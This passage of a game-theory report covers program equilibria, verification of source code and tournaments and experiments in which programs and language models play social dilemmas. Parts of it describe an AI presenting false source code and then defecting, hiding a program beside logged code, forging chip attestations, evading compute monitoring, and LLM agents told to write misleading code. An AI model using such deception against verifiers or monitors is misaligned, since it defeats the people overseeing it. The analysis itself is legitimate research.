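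When an inspector checks both players' programs, cooperation doesn't need Bagwell's mixed equilibrium. Column's program can't treat a flag as a false alarm, because the inspector also checks how it responds to flags. Column's owner also has no reason to submit a more forgiving program, since cooperating with a flagged opponent lowers Column's payoff by 1.

### A noisy measure of similarity

The similarity number studied in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* can be noisy without ruling out full cooperation. The paper's main example uses this report's payoffs with 1 added to each, which changes nothing about the players' incentives. Each player submits only a threshold θ. The program cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most θ, and otherwise defects. The perceived difference is

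|θ₁ − θ₂| + *Z*,

where *Z* is random noise, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which each program draws separately.

If Row's threshold is 1/2 and Column's is 3/4, the true difference is 1/4. Row then cooperates with probability 1/4 and Column with probability 1/2. If both choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate, because the noise never exceeds 1. If Row then lowers its threshold by a small amount *δ*, Row's program cooperates with probability 1 − 2*δ*, which raises Row's expected payoff by 2*δ*. But Column's program cooperates with probability 1 − *δ*, which lowers Row's expected payoff by 3*δ*. Row loses *δ* overall, so it is an equilibrium for both to choose a threshold of 1.

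There are other equilibria. The paper proves that if the noise is uniform between 0 and some ε, the players can be in equilibrium at any shared threshold above 0 and up to ε. In each of these equilibria, both players cooperate with the same probability, which can be small. It is also an equilibrium for both players never to cooperate. The size of ε doesn't affect how much cooperation is possible, because players who expect more noise can choose higher thresholds.

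The shape of the noise affects how often players can cooperate. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by only 2, and the noise has a single peak, the players' thresholds must be equal and no higher than the peak. With bell-shaped noise, half the readings between identical programs fall above the peak, so these players can cooperate at most half the time.

The paper proves a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's using a signal with only two values, which tells the programs only whether both players submitted the agreed policies. With the right signal, the programs can support all the same outcomes, including very unequal ones.

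Signals based on more natural measures of similarity rule out many of those outcomes. Two programs that treat each other differently can't be very similar, so we would expect similar programs to share the gains equally. The paper proves this for symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. The measure must meet a few conditions, including that no program seems more similar to a given program than its own copy does. There is then a single best equilibrium payoff, and both players get it. UnequalBot's payoffs of 2.5 and 0.5 would no longer be an efficient equilibrium outcome. A less informative signal can therefore make it easier for the players to agree.

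### Eight programs and three groups of equilibria

Duclaux and colleagues computed what happens when players choose from a fixed library of programs, varying how much the players know about one another. Their payoffs are the ones used here. They began with full information and eight programs. The last column of the table, calculated from their outcomes, gives each program's average payoff if it is equally likely to meet any of the eight.

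| Program | What it does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | always cooperates | 0.88 |
| **DefectBot** | always defects | 0.75 |
| **TitForTatBot** | does what the opponent does against CooperateBot | 1.63 |
| **DBot** | does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot | 0 |
| **OBot** | cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 1.38 |
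| **EBot** | defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that imitates its opponents | 0.88 |
| **DupocBot** | defects unless it proves that the opponent cooperates | 1.88 |
| **CupodBot** | cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects | 0.88 |

Players may choose among these programs at random. The equilibria then fall into three groups:

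- **Full cooperation.** Both players always cooperate and get 2. Each can submit DupocBot alone or mix it with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both.
- **Partial cooperation.** Each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each averages 1.5.
- **Full defection.** Each player submits DefectBot, or mixes it with OBot, choosing OBot at most a third of the time. Each gets 0.

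DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submits it with probability at least 1/9. It prevents other programs from exploiting the mixture. If a player mixed only CooperateBot and DupocBot and chose CooperateBot more than two thirds of the time, DefectBot would average a payoff of more than 2 against that player. Similarly, choosing TitForTatBot too often would make it profitable to submit OBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against TitForTatBot.

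To see which equilibria a population reaches, Duclaux and colleagues simulated *replicator dynamics*, in which programs meet at random and a program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's. All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 of them, DupocBot and TitForTatBot in 30, DupocBot alone in 8, and CooperateBot and DupocBot in 7. DupocBot's final share was never below 15%.

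The averages in the table help explain this. In a population with equal shares of each program, DupocBot grows fastest and DefectBot shrinks. DefectBot earns 3 against either CooperateBot or DBot and 0 against every other program, so its growth depends on programs that it helps to eliminate.

These results depend on which programs are included. Removing CupodBot changed neither the three rates of cooperation nor where the populations ended up. Adding two "trolls" also left the rates unchanged, but only 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One troll cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, so DefectBot scores 3 against it and DupocBot scores 0. When the simulation stopped, 23 populations were still at full defection. Adding two more proof-based programs brought the share reaching full cooperation back to 100%. One of them, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation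 implies the opponent's, and the troll doesn't defect against it.

The outcomes of DupocBot against DBot and EBot also depend on the unsolved problem about the length of proofs. The results above assume that DupocBot doesn't find the proof it needs in either case and so defects. If it finds both proofs, there are two more equilibria with partial cooperation, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still at full defection at the end.

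### When programs know less about each other

Duclaux and colleagues then replaced the opponent's code with a belief about which of the eight programs the opponent is. The belief gives each program a weight proportional to exp(−*d*/λ), where *d* is its distance from the program the opponent really submitted and λ determines how vague the belief is. Closer programs therefore get more weight. They measured distance in two ways. Behavioural distance is the number of opponents against which two programs act differently. Syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one.

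The *transparency level t* is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that an average signal removes. At *t* = 0 the signal reveals nothing about the opponent, and at *t* = 1 it identifies the opponent's program exactly. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so at *t* = 0.48 an average signal provides about 1.44 bits.

Each program also has a *caution level* α. It works out which of the opponent's possible programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is at least α. Duclaux and colleagues varied *t* in steps of 0.01. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

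| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and programs that insist on certainty need full transparency. Syntactic signals support cooperation with less transparency than behavioural signals when caution is low, but the reverse is true when caution is 0.8 or 0.9.

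The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. The same change occurs at every caution level in the table, for both kinds of signal. At all higher levels of transparency, full cooperation remains an equilibrium and every population reaches it, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. With behavioural signals, the partially cooperative equilibrium usually appears at a higher transparency than full cooperation does (0.71 when caution is 0.8).

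Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection except in three cases, all under behavioural signals: at a transparency of 0.03 with a caution level of 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 with a caution level of 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 with a caution level of 0.9. Two other equilibria exist in these cases, in which both players cooperate with probability 1/6 and 1/3 respectively. The populations cycled among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot without ever settling, and mutual cooperation occurred about 20% of the time on average. Just above each of these ranges, cooperation disappeared again, so a little more transparency sometimes meant less cooperation.

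The single threshold also depends on the assumption about DupocBot's unresolved proofs. If DupocBot finds them, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, and populations still reach it. But at the higher caution levels, full cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency and then impossible again as transparency rises, so Duclaux and colleagues don't claim a threshold for that case.

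A transparency of 0.48 can't be compared directly with an inspector who catches 48% of swaps, because the inspector makes random mistakes, while a program always produces the same belief, however vague. At any transparency above 0, each of the eight programs produces a different belief. A program written to recognise the exact belief its own copy produces could therefore cooperate with copies, like CliqueBot, at transparencies far below those in the table. None of the eight does this, so the thresholds measure how much information these programs need, and a cleverer program might need less.

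## Can hardware, cryptography or joint construction replace the trusted party?

A certifier can take bribes, and two players may not know of anyone they both trust. Several technologies do part of a certifier's job, and people interested in cooperation between AI systems have proposed others. To replace the certifier, each would have to cover all six parts of the guarantee, from the text the opponent reads to the action the player takes.

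### Chips that sign what they run

In remote attestation, a computer chip signs a statement about the program it has loaded. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise its signatures. When Row's program starts in a protected part of the chip, called a secure enclave, the chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program does. Column sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hash, so Row can't reuse an old statement. Column then compiles the source code Row disclosed and checks that the compiled program has the same hash.

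If the chip works as designed, the disclosed program is loaded on a processor of a known type, and Row's other software can't alter it. Column still doesn't know whether this program will choose Row's action. In *Proof of Collusion*, an essay about how AI systems might verify one another, Nisan Stiennon describes an AI that writes DupocBot, presents it as its own source code, and then defects after the other side cooperates. The AI's proofs about DupocBot were correct, but the AI was a different program. Stiennon thinks one could solve this problem with a combination of secure enclaves, secure boot (which lets a machine start only approved software), audits of chip factories and proofs about chip designs.

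The gap is easier to close if some part of the game can reject unsigned moves. Suppose the enclave creates a signing key that never leaves it, and the disk in Tennenholtz's example accepts an order to open or stay shut only if the order is signed with that key. Row's other programs can then block the enclave's orders but can't substitute their own.

The players must now trust the physical machine and its manufacturer, who could certify a false key. In October 2025, academic researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, which required physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers obtained signing keys from Intel server processors, in some cases on fully updated machines, and showed that anyone with such a key can forge statements about what a machine is running. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections.

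That may satisfy a cloud customer who worries mainly about remote intruders. In a program game, however, Row has the strongest motive to cheat and may own the machine. Against an opponent who runs CliqueBot, Row's payoff is 1 higher with a false statement than with a true one. If one stolen key costs Row *c* and fools *n* opponents, Row gains by cheating whenever *n* is greater than *c*, which can happen even when *c* is large if Row plays often enough. The players could put Row's machine in a building that Row can't enter, but then whoever runs the building is a trusted third party.

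### Contracts on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, using a protocol to agree on its contents. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger. Every computer that checks the ledger runs the same contract text by the same rules, so nobody can show one contract and run another.

Suppose Row owns a digital token worth 1 to Row and 3 to Column, and Column owns one worth 1 to Column and 3 to Row. If "cooperate" means giving the token away, the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. The players can write a contract that swaps the tokens if both players deposit theirs by a deadline, and otherwise returns any token deposited. A player who deposits a token gains 2 if the other player does too, and 0 otherwise. Keeping the token gains a player 0, unless the other player gives theirs away for nothing.

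For these tokens, the contract meets the whole guarantee. Ethereum, a widely used network for smart contracts, charges for every step of computation, so no contract can run forever. The contract also carries out the result it computes, because a token belongs to whoever the ledger lists as its owner. The players still have to trust that no group controls enough of the network to rewrite the ledger. They also have to check that the contract has no bugs and no clause that lets somebody replace its code later.

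The contract can't act outside the ledger. If a token stands for a car, the contract can change the registered owner but can't hand over the keys. But it can hold a deposit and confiscate it from a player who defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deposit of just over 1 is enough to deter defection if every defection is detected, but someone has to report each defection to the contract.

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses deposits to keep cloud computing companies honest. A client gives the same task to two companies and compares their answers. This works unless the companies agree to return the same wrong answer, which would save them the work. Under the Prisoner's contract, both companies pay a deposit, and a company caught cheating forfeits it. If the other company was honest, it receives the forfeited deposit, minus some costs. Each company then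 gains by betraying a plan to collude, much as each prisoner gains by defecting. Defecting here means doing the work properly, which benefits the client.

But the companies can write a contract too. In the Colluder's contract, the company that proposes the fraud offers the other a bribe, and both put down deposits that they lose if they break the plan. If the deposits are large enough, colluding becomes the best choice for both. The contract thus lets two cheats cooperate, as CliqueBot does for two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their cooperation harms the client.

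The client can respond with the Traitor's contract, which rewards one company for reporting the fraud and exempts it from punishment. The Colluder's contract covers only the answers the companies return, so the reporting company can return the agreed wrong answer, keep its deposit, and still inform the client. Each company expects the other to do this, so neither proposes collusion. Dong and colleagues prove that honest work without collusion is then the only sequential equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium.

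The scheme still includes a trusted third party, who settles the matter if the answers disagree or someone reports fraud. Rational companies behave well because this party can step in, so it never has to. Running each contract on Ethereum cost less than a dollar in 2017.

A public ledger also makes it easy to commit first. Column could publish an irrevocable program that offers Row barely more than mutual defection, like the earlier one that cooperates only 40% of the time, and leave Row to accept or get nothing. To prevent this, both players can first publish hashes of their programs and reveal the texts only when both hashes are on the ledger. A program changed in between would no longer match its hash.

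### Proofs of the output

Cryptographers can also prove that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Whoever ran the program attaches a short proof to the result, and anyone can check the proof much faster than repeating the computation. In a program game, the proof would show whether *p*₁(*p*₂) is "cooperate" or "defect". A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement being proved is true, would let Row keep part of *p*₁ secret.

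If a move counts only when it comes with a valid proof, it no longer matters what else Row's computer is running. When both players have submitted CliqueBot, Row can't prove that its program chose "defect", because the program chose "cooperate". But Row could withhold its proof. If the rules treat a missing proof as defection, Row gets 3 by sending nothing while Column proves that its program cooperates. The rules therefore have to hold back both moves until both proofs arrive, and count both players as defecting if either proof is missing, so that Row gets 0 by sending nothing.

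For UnequalBot, the proof must also use a random number that neither player can control or replace. Otherwise, player 1 could repeat the random draw until it came out "defect" and prove only that run. The lottery from fight-or-relinquish could supply this number if both players commit to their own numbers before either reveals theirs.

Dong and colleagues estimated that such proofs usually take between a thousand and a billion times as much work as the computation itself, which is why they turned to deposits. Those figures are from 2017, and provers have improved since. In 2025, zkPyTorch's developers reported that their tool, which proves what a neural network computed, took about 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a version of the language model Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Without a proof, a good home computer can produce several such tokens a second. A modern prover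 can easily handle CliqueBot, which only compares two short texts. The extra computation is a serious obstacle only when the player is something like a large neural network.

Something still has to make sure that moves without proofs don't count. A smart contract can reject token transfers that lack a proof, but it can't stop an army from marching without one. The players also have to trust the mathematics of the proof system and the software that checks the proofs.

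Secure computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their private inputs. Two players could use it to run their programs against each other without a referee. According to *On Fairness in Secure Computation* (Gordon, 2010), results from the 1980s show that such protocols can guarantee nearly every desirable property for any computation of practical length. The exception is fairness, which requires that nobody receives their output unless everyone does.

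Fairness matters if the outputs are valuable in themselves. In the token example, suppose the protocol gives each player a signed order that transfers the other's token. If Row receives Column's order first and disconnects, Row gets 3 and Column gets −1. The computer scientist Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't toss a perfectly fair coin by exchanging messages if one of them may quit early. A smart contract that holds both tokens stops either player from taking the other's token without giving up their own, but the players must then trust the blockchain as well.

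### Is anything else running?

In a later discussion on LessWrong, someone asked how one AI could be sure what source code another was running, since the other could send a false file. One commenter treated this as an ordinary empirical question and suggested that Column could attach instruments to Row's processor, copy the contents of its memory, reconstruct the program from the copy and prove things about it. The commenter called this a hard, unsolved problem. Even a perfect copy would describe the machine only at the moment Column took it, and Row could install a different program later.

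Another participant proposed auditable computation. Row keeps detailed logs, and Column may inspect them at any time to check that they match both the disclosed code and Row's observed behavior. If the logs are detailed enough, Column could conclude that the disclosed program is running. But the same participant pointed out that the logs can't rule out another program running at the same time. This defeats the proposal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Row can run CliqueBot, log every step accurately, and let DefectBot make the move.

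To prove the negative, Column has to know something about all of Row's computing resources. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how an inspector might monitor an AI data centre, for example to enforce a ban on training new models. Devices on the network cables record the machines' work. The data centre's owner keeps the records, which contain business secrets, and gives the inspector only signed hashes of them. The inspector can later demand the record behind any hash and have several different trusted devices repeat the computation. To make work harder to hide, the design also includes counting the available computing resources, wiping memory, and physically monitoring a site with no outside connections.

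Such a system replaces trust in one certifier with trust in the recording devices, the computers that repeat the work, and whoever watches the site. If several different computers repeat the work, a cheat has to corrupt all of them. Because the checks happen after the event, they depend on fines, as the auditor's did. If the inspector rechecks only one record in 20, the fine has to be at least 20 times what a false record is worth to the cheat.

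Critics of the design objected that the monitoring would slow down both honest and forbidden work, so people would move serious work to machines outside the system. The inspector knows nothing about unenrolled machines, and Row needs only one to evade inspection.

The participant who raised the problem of proving a negative also suggested occupying Row's spare capacity. Suppose Row's computers can do 100 units of work an hour and the agreed program needs 30. Column could require Row to use the other 70 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding an input that produces a given hash. If Row solves them all on time, it should have no capacity left for a secret program. Someone else suggested a variation based on timing. If deceiving takes slightly more computation than being honest, a player whose hardware is precisely known might reveal its deception by answering late.

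Others replied that Row could pretend to have slower machines than it does, or find a faster way to do the work than Column thought possible. Column would also have to persuade Row to waste most of its capacity.

A more basic difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma is that DefectBot only returns one word, so a millionth of Row's capacity is plenty to run it. Occupying spare capacity could reveal a secret job that needs a great deal of computation, such as training a large AI model, but it can't stop Row from changing a single move.

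### Building the agent together

Tim Freeman, a contributor to the SL4 mailing list on advanced AI, suggested replacing the player instead of inspecting it. In his proposal, agent A proves to agent B that it runs source code S by agreeing to be replaced. A and B jointly monitor the construction of a new agent, A′, and see that it is built to run S. A then gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down.

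Two agents can also use this method to build a single successor for both. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares them to two companies that could either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss deals because one side lacks information. A merger avoids some of these problems, but its managers and employees still have their own interests. Dai argues that AIs could avoid that problem too, by building a new AI to maximize a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would need to verify it only once, during construction, which Dai thinks is much easier than verifying an AI that already exists.

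In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the successor gives weight *w* to Row's payoff and 1 − *w* to Column's. Cooperating on Row's behalf costs Row 1 and gives Column 3, so the successor does it if 3(1 − *w*) > *w*, or *w* < 3/4. Similarly, it cooperates on Column's behalf if *w* > 1/4. For any weight between these limits, both players get 2. Outside them, the successor exploits one player to benefit the other, and the exploited player would do better not to merge. These limits are this report's own calculation.

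Dai also considers minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goal if a trusted third party verified the change. Groups could then join with other groups in the same way, but Dai notes that this might stop when only two groups are left, because nobody remains to act as the third party. Joint construction doesn't need a third party, since each side inspects the work itself.

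Another reader asked for a version simple enough to program, and the reply described a game with a construction service. Each player sends the service a program, and the service builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player can then hand their move to the machine or keep it. The agreed program cooperates if everyone submitted it and handed over their moves, and otherwise defects. The payoffs are the same as for signing up with a mediator, so joint construction amounts to two players building their own mediator. However, the service's honesty is an assumption of the model, while in Freeman's proposal the players have to establish it by watching.

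In a related model that covers other games, each player names a target outcome and a fallback action, and the joint machine carries out the target if both players named the same one. In two-player games, this makes possible every outcome that gives each player at least the minimax payoff, much as Tennenholtz's programs do.

If A and B build separate replacements, one of them has to hand over its resources first, and the other might then keep everything. They can avoid this by building a single successor together. If they program it to act exactly as A would have if B fails to transfer, and exactly as B would have if A fails to, neither loses anything by transferring first.

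Another proposal is to transfer the resources gradually. If the players divide each side of the exchange into 100 equal parts, a player who stops after receiving one part gains only 0.03, and the other loses only 0.01. But if both know which part is the last, each still has an incentive to withhold it, and the argument about a known last round applies. Some resources, such as legal privileges, can't be divided at all.

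### Does a successor only move the problem?

One participant in the discussion about source code thought that trusting a jointly built successor was the original problem in another form, because an agent could secretly build a second, disloyal successor or fail to shut down as promised. The participant also asked why the agents couldn't carry out the agreement themselves if a successor could.

In answer to the last question, a defender of the proposal said that the agents could carry out the agreement themselves, but that neither trusts the other to do its part. The defender also suggested quantifying the disagreement by adding a chance of detecting a cheat before it takes effect and the option of building nothing.

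Suppose Row can add a hidden rule that makes the successor defect for Row and cooperate for Column. Column notices the rule with probability *q* before handing anything over, in which case the deal is cancelled and both get 0. Row then faces the same choice as a player who might swap programs just before an inspection, and with the payoffs used here, Row stays honest if *q* is at least one third. If *q* is exactly one third, taking part is worthwhile for Column as long as the probability that Row is honest is at least one quarter.

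The critic is right that building something together doesn't make it trustworthy, and that the players still have to inspect it. Joint construction makes the inspection easier, because Column can examine each part before it goes in, while Row hasn't yet received anything, and nobody else is present to take a bribe. Whether this lifts *q* above one third depends on what they are building. Two players could easily check a machine that runs CliqueBot, but a large neural network might contain a hidden rule that nobody could find. If the players buy their chips, they also have to trust the factory, which is why Stiennon's list includes audits of chip fabs.

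The objection about secret agents applies to some games but not others. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma over disk space or tokens, Column only needs to know that the successor controls Row's disk or token. The old Row, even if it hasn't shut down, can then run any program without affecting the outcome. The successor's control is easier to establish than the absence of any other running program.

In a dispute between two countries, almost anything a player has kept back could affect the outcome. The defender compared a joint successor with the United Nations, which states set up and fund for shared purposes, and the critic replied that the UN can't enforce its decisions. The comparison fails on the point that matters most to Freeman's proposal, because UN members keep their armies. A successor that received only the weapons both sides declared would be in a similar position, and each side would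 again have to prove that it had nothing else.

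## What have tournaments and experiments shown?

In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong entered programs in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. AlexMennen, a forum member, announced the tournament, ran the programs and published the results. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) mistakenly credits the tournament to another member, Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper on FairBot.

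### The 2013 tournament

Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function played every other entry once and had ten seconds to choose an action. If both programs cooperated, each got 2 points, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. A program that crashed or ran out of time got what it would have earned by cooperating, and its opponent got what it would have earned against a defector. The entrant with the most points won half a bitcoin.

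AlexMennen's tournament, like Tennenholtz's model, ran the same code that opponents read. But its rules excluded the simplest equilibrium, in which CliqueBots cooperate with exact copies of themselves. Nobody could enter twice or copy another entrant's code, and no program played against itself, so a CliqueBot would have defected against everyone. To cooperate safely, a program had to analyse or simulate its opponents.

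*Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries and reports that the top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Participants who read the published code confirmed this. The winner, Margaret Sy, had submitted a program that defected 80% of the time, and the next two programs defected half the time. But each pair of programs met only once, so a random program's score depended heavily on luck. One participant ran the whole tournament another 100 times:

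| Entrant | What the program did | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margaret Sy** | defected 80% of the time, at random | 39 | 34.95 |
| **rpglover64** | defected half the time, at random | 38 | 32.03 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | defected half the time, at random | 36 | 32.48 |
| **selbram** | defected against every opponent | 34 | 36.15 |
| **Quinn** | defected except against three programs that always cooperated | 33 | 37.08 |
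| **CooperateBot** | always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

In the reruns, Quinn and selbram took the first two places by defecting almost all the time. Margaret Sy came third, and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh. Glass writes that attempts to analyse code failed so thoroughly that programs playing at random won. The reruns suggest that the random programs won the original tournament by luck, but they also confirm that analysis produced little mutual cooperation among the leaders. Selbram's program was meant to imitate opponents that simulated it properly. Selbram had expected many similar entries and a good deal of cooperation, but the program cooperated with nobody.

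It scored well because many opponents were easy to exploit. By this report's arithmetic, its 34 points came from 1 point in each of its 20 matches and 2 more from each of the seven opponents that cooperated with it. A participant who checked those seven found that five would always have cooperated with DefectBot. CooperateBot's average of 26.12 means that about 13 of its 20 opponents cooperated with it, although they could have defected safely. Another entrant's program didn't finish last even though it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, which the entrant had noticed before the deadline but didn't fix.

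One participant thought the most ambitious entrants had focused on outwitting each other and neglected the simple programs. Another replied that this was partly deliberate, because some tricks meant for complex opponents made simple ones harder to exploit. A tournament score depends on who else enters, but equilibria are less sensitive to weak entries, because adding strictly dominated programs to a list leaves its equilibria unchanged, as Duclaux and colleagues note.

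Only first place won a prize, which also gave participants a reason to lower their rivals' scores. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and get 0 instead of 1. Quinn got 1 either way, but the delay could help Quinn win by lowering a rival's score. Several participants complained that the single prize had turned a game in which both players could gain into a contest for rank.

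### The 2014 tournament

In 2014, a forum member called tetronian2 organised a successor in which programs, written in Haskell, could run each other but not read each other's code. The tournament software supplied the simulator, so entrants no longer had to build their own. The organiser also reduced the penalty for running out of time.

Eleven programs entered. A participant who traced the matches found that in at least two of them the field shrank in stages until only Cheese and DMRB were left. The contest is weak evidence about simulation because each match was a *repeated* Prisoner's Dilemma, so programs could reward and punish past moves without simulating anything. One entry, AnderBot, did this by cooperating on the first turn and playing tit for tat for the next ten.

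Another entrant noticed after submitting that two lines of their program had terms in the wrong order. A certificate would not have helped, since it guarantees only that the submitted code runs, not that it does what its author meant.

### Language models that read and write programs

The people who entered these tournaments often misjudged programs, including their own. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models judge programs more accurately.

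The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Each model had to say whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Comments were removed and informative names replaced to make sure the models relied on the code's logic. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time with the class names hidden and 84% of the time with every name scrambled. A smaller model, Mistral Small, improved from 40% to 80% on the original code when told to reason step by step. The models made more mistakes on strategies that randomise.

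These scores would be more than good enough for the inspector described earlier. If o4-mini made mistakes equally often on cheats and honest players, it would catch 88% of cheats and wrongly flag 12% of honest players. With that many false alarms, an inspector needs to catch only 41% of cheats to keep players honest. But the library's programs weren't written to fool a reader, and cheats would try to fool the inspector. The question was also narrow. PrudentBot would count as uncooperative because it defects against CooperateBot, although it cooperates with its own copy.

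In the writing test, agents built on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program that played ten rounds against another agent's program. After seeing the results and each other's code, both agents wrote new programs, for ten versions in all. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing ten times. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped, for example with misleading code.

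The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that often wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not score much higher than the agents they played against. The cooperative agents concentrated on defending themselves. The other types exploited them, but only moderately.

The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. These variants base their moves on earlier rounds, so they would work just as well against an opponent whose code they couldn't read. The experiment therefore shows that models can write sensible strategies for a repeated game, but it provides little evidence about whether they would find an equilibrium like CliqueBot's in a game played once.

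The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins, each in one player's colour. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one. The programs grew more complex in this game. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations of the three types, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

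### Strategies in plain language

Glass argues that if a language model will read and summarise the opponent's code, the players might as well submit the summary. In his game, each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's document implies.

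Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Glass values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The payoffs from a pair of turns are:

| | Other shares | Other takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player shares** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **Player takes** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

These payoffs have the same order as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sharing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.68 and raises the other's by 3.43, about five times as much. With this report's payoffs, the ratio is three.

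Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions for the nine strategies. Mirror, which shares with strategies that would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. Generous, which always shares, came eighth with 48.08, and Selfish, which always takes, came last with 40.43. Only Generous shared with Selfish.

The second- and third-placed strategies treat Generous differently. Cooperation coalition takes from anyone who always shares, because such players support the selfish. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry therefore take from each other, although both reward cooperation and punish selfishness. In Glass's simulations, a population can become stable with either strategy. But a population with Chivalry is stable only if sharing gives the other player more than four times what the sharer gives up, so a ratio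 of three would favour Cooperation coalition.

Mirror has the defect that Rubinstein found in "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does". When two Mirrors meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking both satisfy the rule. FairBot and GroundedFairBot avoid this problem by design, but Glass's model chose sharing without such a safeguard. In the one exchange he reproduces in full, it had to predict what a population of Mirrors would do, and it reasoned that such a strategy is cooperative in nature. Glass concedes that this answer doesn't follow from logic alone and suggests that the model was following the author's evident intention. Mirror's success therefore depends partly on the model that interprets it.

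Glass had two other models repeat all 81 decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original decision in 79 cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 78. All the disputed cases involved judgements such as whether a strategy counts as supporting the selfish. So different models usually read an honest document the same way.

The rankings are less reliable as a guide to which strategy to choose. Six of the nine strategies shared with at least seven of the nine, so the field was cooperative. Glass notes that a strategy here, like a program, is dominant only relative to a given list. The model also only interpreted the strategies, so the results don't show which one a model would submit for itself.

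### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Glass suggests adding published strategies to *CoopEval*, a benchmark that compares other ways of getting language models to cooperate. In it, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025 play four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. With nothing added to the games, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

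The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent history. A mediator chose for the players who delegated to it, and a contract required players to pay each other depending on what they did. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

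In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulated population shifted towards the more successful models.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's history only** | 0.32 | not computed |
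| **Reputation, with the history of past partners too** | 0.23 | not computed |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. In the reputation games, the models cooperated less when they had a fuller history. With a mediator, much of the shortfall in cooperation came from GPT-4o, which sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but randomised anyway to stay unpredictable.

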